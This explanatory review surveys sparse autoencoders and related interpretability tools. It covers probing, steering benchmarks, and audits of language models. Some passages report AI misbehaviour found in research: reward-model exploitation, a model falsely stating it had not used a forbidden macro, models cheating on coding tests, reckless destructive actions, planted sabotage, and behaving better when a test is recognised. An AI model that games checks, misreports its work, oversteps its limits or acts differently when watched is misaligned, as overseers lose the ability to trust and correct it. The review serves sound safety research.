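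They also tried eight datasets in which the test texts differed from the training texts, and the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on these. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team translated the sentences into French, the latent scored only 0.64 because it doesn't activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked in several languages, but researchers can't assume that other latents will.

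Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%, which suggests that most of the apparent gain had come from comparing autoencoder probes with a weak baseline.

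The team compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later ones scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task with an obvious use, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests in their training data came with jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but only asked how many words it had. The team tested on unfamiliar data, using requests from other collections, new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions about alarming text, such as to repeat it in capitals.

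An ordinary linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

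The autoencoder seems to lose some of the information the task needs. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may pick up a mixture of many concepts. An autoencoder could then work as intended and still be the wrong tool. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell how much each explanation contributes, and came to doubt whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

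The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported failures at probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform simpler tools. They didn't call the method useless, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The decision is informative mainly because the team had invested so much in autoencoders, but it is still one team's view of how to spend its time.

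### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared autoencoders with other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. They gave Gemma 2 ordinary instructions while steering it towards the concept. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

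$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that only writes "bridge bridge bridge" therefore scores zero.

The simplest competitor was a prompt telling the model to include the concept. Another was LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on example replies. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. Wu's team also entered their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows give later results from a reply to the benchmark.

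| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor machine-written labels explain part of the original result, and their detection tests suggest the same. Averaged over two models, the latents scored an AUC of 0.695 at detecting the concepts in their labels, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means. When the team chose the best latent for each concept using training examples instead of labels, the AUC rose to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the texts weren't a demanding test of what latents can detect. The latents chosen with training examples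 were also no better at steering than those chosen by label.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which builds on the difference between what activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output. One latent in an early layer activates on the word "primary". When the team amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer makes the word "hair" more likely, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

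To find latents of the second sort, Arad's team first used each latent's output direction to list the 20 tokens it should promote. They then ran the model on the words "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and checked whether any of those tokens had become likely. If the highest-ranked of them has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the model's output gets the value

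$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p,$$

and the latent's output score is the amount by which amplification raises $P$. The test needs no examples of the concept. The last row of the table includes only latents that scored at least 0.1.

With this selection, autoencoders came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, although a plain prompt still scored about twice as high. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared when the team reran the benchmark with all the latents, so that part did not come from better selection. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the scoring model is inconsistent. The selected latents also cover only some of the concepts, while the other methods had to attempt all of them. Arad and colleagues can therefore predict well which latents will be good for steering, but someone who needs a particular concept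 may find that its latent was not selected.

In a newer reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) put more of the blame on the labels. They labelled latents with the tags that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". On several of the sites, latents labelled this way steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Adding the output score helped only modestly. Prompts still worked better, and the test again covered only the best matches, up to 50 per site.

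Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents in a finished product, since it amounts to "controlled damage" to the model. They see it as a way for researchers to check a latent's label. That seems a sensible use, and it doesn't require latents to work better than prompts.

Researchers also can't make up for a weak latent just by adding more latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the usual ways of ranking latents improved steering steadily as the number of latents grew. Past a certain point, latents that had little effect or steered the model in the wrong direction outweighed the useful ones.

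### Steering to another language

Autoencoders fell even further behind in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a plain difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3. Adjusting individual neurons scored 80.1, and simply asking for the language scored about 67. (The plain direction failed on some languages that prompts handled fairly well. For Maltese it scored 16, against 69 for a prompt in English.)

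It would be easy to conclude that the autoencoder ruined a good direction, but the two methods are more alike than their scores suggest. The plain method subtracts the model's average activation in the source language from its average in the target language. The autoencoder version does the same subtraction with the codes and then decodes the result. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the average activations, $\Delta z$ the difference between the average codes, and $\Delta e$ the difference between the average reconstruction errors. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so at any given layer

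$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z = \Delta x - \Delta e.$$

The two directions differ only by $\Delta e$, the difference between the autoencoder's reconstruction errors in the two languages. If the autoencoder reconstructs both languages well, $\Delta e$ is small and the methods push the model in almost the same direction.

A gap of 42 points could therefore mean that the dictionary handles many languages badly, perhaps because its training text contained little of them, but it could also come from other differences in the set-up. The plain method used layer 20 and the autoencoder used layer 25, since each method ran at its best setting and dictionaries existed for only five layers. Both used a strength of 5, but for the autoencoder this number sets the size of the change in the code, which can become larger or smaller once decoded. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the plain method as a whole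 did better, but that the comparison can't show whether the dictionary was the reason. The autoencoder's usual loss of information doesn't explain the gap, because the benchmark adds the reconstruction error back after steering.

Running both methods at layer 20, with pushes of the same length, would settle much of this. The result would still be weak evidence about individual latents, because the method changes many of them at once.

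### Why the studies disagree

Some studies do report that autoencoders help. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues find that papers with opposite conclusions have often tested different things. For instance, a method called LangSAE improves multilingual search by removing information about language, so that a question in one language can match a document in another. *CLaS-Bench* gives higher scores to methods that strengthen that same information, so a latent for "this text is German" would be useful there but unhelpful for multilingual search.

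The methods also receive different information. LatDefuse edits latents to fix wrong answers caused by misleading documents, but it needs the correct answer to compute the edit. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how well a system would do if it had to detect the mistake itself.

Whether autoencoders win at classification depends on what they are compared with, as it did with Anthropic's probes. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that autoencoder classifiers beat ordinary ones, but their ordinary classifiers saw only the last token. According to the survey, this may not fully explain why they disagree with Kantamneni's team, because the two groups also chose their latents and built their classifiers differently.

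The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how impressive a result looks. In one study in the survey, researchers used Gemma 2 2B to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, and strengthened a circuit of latents related to sentiment. With one prompt, this raised the model's F1 from 45% to 82%. With another, the model already scored 86%, and the same kind of intervention added only 3 points.

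The survey lists these differences but can't show how much of the disagreement each one causes, because few studies change one thing at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose experiments that would do this by testing several dictionaries with the same rules for choosing latents and deciding when to intervene. Until someone runs them, their practical advice is to start with a well-tuned probe for a known concept, and to try a plain activation direction before using a dictionary. They think an autoencoder is more attractive when a researcher wants a large set of features to explore or reuse for many questions.

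### Finding unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues drew a similar distinction in a 2025 position paper, arguing that autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts but not to acting on known ones. For a known concept, a probe can use any direction in the activations, while an autoencoder is limited to a fixed list of directions learned without the labels, so there is little reason to expect the autoencoder to do better in most cases. But a probe needs labels, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

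This explains the failures above well, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are good at discovery. Some of the best evidence for that comes from the same teams that reported the failures. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one for question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the autoencoder probably helped the linear probe that outperformed it.

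Kantamneni's team found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

They also found errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have labeled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar was active on many sentences labeled grammatical, and many of those did look ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels did, probably because the regression had learned some of the labeling errors.

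However, Kantamneni and colleagues then found both problems again without an autoencoder. They ran the logistic regression for the ChatGPT dataset over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The regression for CoLA also flagged sentences that were wrongly marked as grammatical. The team already knew about both problems, so this doesn't prove that they would have noticed either one without the latents. Latents also separate several differences between two groups of texts, which a single probe blends together. But the autoencoder's advantage here may be more convenience than unique ability.

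These discoveries also began with two labelled groups, so the researchers knew which latents to look at. Exploring a dictionary without such groups is harder, because nobody can read it all. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a zoomable map that places latents with similar labels close together. They tried it on 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model, and came across a rare latent for dashes and list markers in a region about punctuation. This is a modest find, and they didn't test whether people discover more with the map than with an ordinary search. The map also depends on machine-written labels, so a badly labelled latent will end up in the wrong place.

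Autoencoders might have a clearer advantage in finding differences between models. A researcher can't learn how further training has changed a model just by reading a dataset. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe MNEME, a method that compares a model's latents before and after an update to diagnose side effects. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which latents exposed unwanted features in a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. But they note that successes like this tend to come from a single example, and some lack a strong comparison.

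There is decent evidence that latents can show researchers things they weren't looking for, but very little that they do this better than other methods. For datasets, the obvious alternative is to have a language model read a sample of the texts and report anything odd, but none of these studies tried it. A fair test would be to hide a known flaw in a dataset or a model and compare how quickly different teams find it with and without an autoencoder. AI companies have tried something close to this when auditing their own models.

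## What have AI companies learned by using features to audit their models?

Auditing a model means searching it for unwanted behaviour or hidden goals, usually before its release. The auditors don't know what they will find, so the task should suit autoencoders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used them for audits. Latents have given their researchers good ideas about why a model behaves as it does, but have revealed few problems that other methods did not.

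### A planted objective

The cleanest test of an audit is to hide something in a model on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their errors.

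*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the version it studied, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained. Training began with invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Noticing the habits alone is not enough.

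Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few for comparing tools, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out.

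Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder was in effect a complicated search engine for its own training text. If so, an auditor who has the text could search it directly. In their experiment, agents with access to the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data did worse, because they mostly searched that instead. Giving agents an autoencoder trained on generic text did not reliably help, whether or not they could search the data. The autoencoder had latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of an error in reward models.

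A single planted objective could be unusual, so Sheshadri's team built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from revealing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

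The agent won 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The three best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts for the test model, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The autoencoder helped little on any type of model.

The autoencoder did help in one case, where the team had trained a model on documents to make it sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation, but in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, because latents for regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools, however, found it in 15 of 16 runs.

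Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder produced a relevant clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This was partly the agent's failure, so a stronger agent or a person might get more from the same latents. The team also had to filter the latents heavily before the agent could use them.

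*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success in these games carries over to behaviour nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. If so, the autoencoder's poor results on them are more discouraging.

### Comparing a model before and after training

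Auditors of a real model often have an earlier version of it, so they can run both versions on the same text and look for latents that are more active in the newer one.

OpenAI used this approach to study a strange effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

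The team's autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and took its input from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and picked the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, defined as those that are malicious or promote illegal or unethical acts. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned.

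The most powerful of the ten, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Because these characters give bad advice, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the whole imitation, including their other habits.

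Some evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The team also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding incorrect answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

The latent also gave an earlier warning than the test questions did. When the team mixed good and bad examples, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions.

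This is some of the best evidence for using latents in audits, but the team had chosen the latent by studying models that misbehaved openly. So they tried ranking latents using only the fine-tuning examples, without the test questions. The toxic persona latent was still in the top 100, so an auditor reading down the list would probably have found it. To show that it mattered, the auditor would still have needed some idea of which behaviour to test.

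Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods, though they did not measure this. Their account doesn't conflict with Google DeepMind's disappointing results, because those came from a task with a known target. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples, without an autoencoder, was enough to suppress the misalignment.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

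Anthropic used a similar comparison to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with it, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The team trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the autoencoder worked about as well on other versions, they ranked its latents by how much their average activation had risen between an early version and the final one.

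The team looked at tests designed to elicit misbehavior, such as a model deleting evidence against itself. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten that had risen most on one or more of these tests. On one set of invented scenarios, the latent for fake or suspicious content had risen the most. For that set, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the latent can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

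Sonnet 4.5 mentioned recognising a test in over 80% of its answers to the invented scenarios, so people could notice this ability without an autoencoder. More worryingly, the latents made it plausible that the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, and behaved better as a result.

To find out, the team suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, and watched what the model did. Ten were latents related to fakery, fiction and similar ideas. The team computed the other four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one, by subtracting one set of activations from the other. The last column of the table shows the highest rate of misaligned actions that resulted from suppressing any one direction.

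| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, suppressing ten random latents by the same amount never led to a misaligned action, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. The effect was also modest. Even with nothing suppressed, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour.

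One of the team's checks used no autoencoder. They exaggerated the difference between an older model and the new one by changing the logits for the next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the new model. As $\alpha$ increased, the answers mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This is consistent with the model sometimes recognising a test without mentioning it.

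Another check gave weaker support. The team took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the activations of four of the latents separated misaligned answers from good ones only slightly better than chance, so the latents explain little of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the directions mix the idea of a test with the idea of good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

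Suppressing the directions found with contrasting prompts also produced misaligned behaviour, so the team could have run the suppression experiment without an autoencoder. The autoencoder contributed the ranking, which suggested that fakery was relevant before anyone had chosen prompts about it, although the growing number of remarks about tests had already suggested the same thing.

### Putting activations into words

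A ranked list of latents still needs an expert to interpret it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a newer method, concedes that such outputs "don't speak for themselves". Like a sparse autoencoder, the new method compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text.

The method uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training reduces the average error

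$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary training, but the verbaliser can't, because its output consists of whole words, which can't be adjusted slightly. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore trained the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely in future if the reconstructor produced an accurate reconstruction from it.

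Both models were first trained on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After this initial training alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could in principle learn to hide information in the choice or order of words. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

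Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reading a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the only obvious cue was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

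The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is about as strong as an independent check can be, because the faulty data exist whether or not anyone trusts the descriptions.

In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had detected the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

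The team checked this by tracing the answer through sparse latents in an attribution graph. Latents for "ends with 91" were already active on the original question, and they outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the calculator's result. This confirmed the early calculation, but it is little evidence of whether the team was right about deception.

### Measuring unspoken recognition of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's answers and counted the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the share of transcripts counted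 as 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 could easily exaggerate the result. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the share of transcripts counted wrongly would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The real error rate must be much lower, because the team counted only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. But it missed some cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model's answers mentioned the test more often than the descriptions did. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how often the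 model recognises a test.

### False statements and cost

The descriptions contain many false statements. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't lower it.

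The team could check only the statements about the text, because nobody has a record of what the model was "thinking" to check the other statements against. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so its description of an activation might include inferences that the original model never made. A sparse latent is much simpler and has less capacity to add made-up content, although its label can still be wrong.

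The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the pair for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. The team considers this roughly the practical limit. Sparse autoencoders and probes need so little computation that companies might run them on every token, which makes them better suited to continuous monitoring.

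### Words against latents

The team compared the two kinds of autoencoder on the model with the hidden objective. They trained both on generic text, without the invented documents, at the same layer just before the middle of the model. They then gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause even without access to the training data, and the tool also raised their success rate when they had all of the data. The sparse autoencoder didn't help in either case.

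In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions included the habit among "known reward model biases".

The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder didn't start with that information. The advantage is legitimate, since a company can copy any model it wants to audit, but the result therefore doesn't show that the activations alone contained the answer in a readable form.

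The advantage also had limits. Descriptions produced from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not errors in reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could have missed the root cause. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. When agents had only the early training data, searching it worked so well that the descriptions added nothing.

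### Did the evidence change any decisions?

Anthropic has continued to use latents on newer models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and an analysis of destructive actions. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the sparse autoencoder read activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through a post-training version of the model. The team selected latents by using gradients to estimate how much each contributed to the model's output. The selected latents had labels including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

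Natural language descriptions suggested a motive for one case of misbehaviour. The instructions for a task forbade macros (stored sequences of commands), but Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the descriptions added only the motive, which is much harder to verify.

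Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it, with interpretability researchers on the team. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which the company found later by monitoring the model's internal use. The latents may have contained a warning, but the team had only a day to interpret them and didn't find one in time.

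According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. This behaviour was visible without looking inside the model, but interpretability work indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Teaching a model that an action is wrong won't help if it already represents the action that way.

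In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to any finding about latents.

There is no public sign that a latent has ever stopped or delayed a release. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came closest to affecting a decision, because it strengthened the case for more realistic tests, but Anthropic already considered the model's open remarks about tests an urgent reason to improve their realism. The Russian answers led to the most concrete discovery, a fault in the training data, but that discovery came from descriptions in words. The persona latent revealed a change that OpenAI's test questions missed, but only in models that the researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples.

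Behavioural audits can also do well without latents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, but its reports exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations correctly classified all five models within two hours.

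Those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some wrote openly about their aims. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be much harder to catch this way, and evidence from activations would be most useful there. Sonnet 4.5 showed a mild form of this behaviour, and in that case the latents gave at least roughly correct evidence.

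## Can researchers go back to reading neurons?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed many neurons have no single meaning. Much of the evidence for this came from an image model and from small or old language models. In 2026 several teams went back to neurons with newer models and better tools, and found that neurons were much easier to read than expected, at least when they activate strongly. If these teams are right, researchers could study a model's neurons directly, without training an autoencoder or losing information to reconstruction error.

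### Two hundred neurons for one grammatical choice

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoder latents on a standard grammar test. The test uses unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measures how much higher the model scores the right verb form ("have") than the wrong one ("has"). They estimated how much each neuron or latent contributed to this gap in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the ones that contributed most, and set the rest to their average values.

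Let $m(C)$ be the average gap when only the circuit $C$ works normally, $m(M)$ the gap in the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap when every unit is at its average. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every unit at its average, and 3.8 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ablated the circuit and left everything else working. If the circuit is complete, almost no gap should remain.

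A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures, and circuits made of latents were no smaller. Results from two Gemma 2 models further supported these findings.

Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. They used the output of the MLP block, after the down-projection matrix has multiplied each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector and added up the results. The entries of that sum have no special meaning, for the same reason that entries of the residual stream have none. Arora's team measured the activations before the down-projection, where each number belongs to one neuron, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

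The rest of the improvement came from a better way of estimating contributions. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers use the gradient, which measures how much the gap would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation gives a quick estimate for every neuron at once, but the estimate is inaccurate where the model's response is curved, as it is in the Swish function used in gated neurons. At an input of 2, Swish has an output of 1.76 and a slope of 1.09, so the estimate is $2 \times 1.09 = 2.18$, which is too high. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between a baseline value and the actual one. The team used ten points, which took ten passes through the model, and the method is known to be noisy in deep models.

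Their replacement, RelP, needs one pass. Swish multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that number as a constant. At an input of 2, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$, which is exactly the function's output. RelP also corrects for the multiplication inside a gated neuron. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the gradient method credits each with the whole product of 12, so RelP halves each credit to 6. The team used these simplifications only to choose the neurons and then tested the circuit in the real model.

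Choosing between two forms of a verb is a very simple behaviour, though. The team also ablated only one kind of unit at a time, so the attention blocks kept working normally, and attention has to carry the information about "secretaries" past "cars". The circuit was much less compact when measured in connections rather than neurons. When the team started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve a little over 80% of the gap.

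The comparison favored autoencoders by letting a circuit of latents include the reconstruction error as one of its units. But the team used existing public dictionaries, and better ones might have given smaller circuits.

### Was mixed meaning a misreading?

A neuron can belong to a small circuit and still have several meanings. In an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this is much rarer than researchers thought. Cammarata helped create that earlier view as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which described the cat-and-car neuron, and of OpenAI's project to label GPT-2's neurons.

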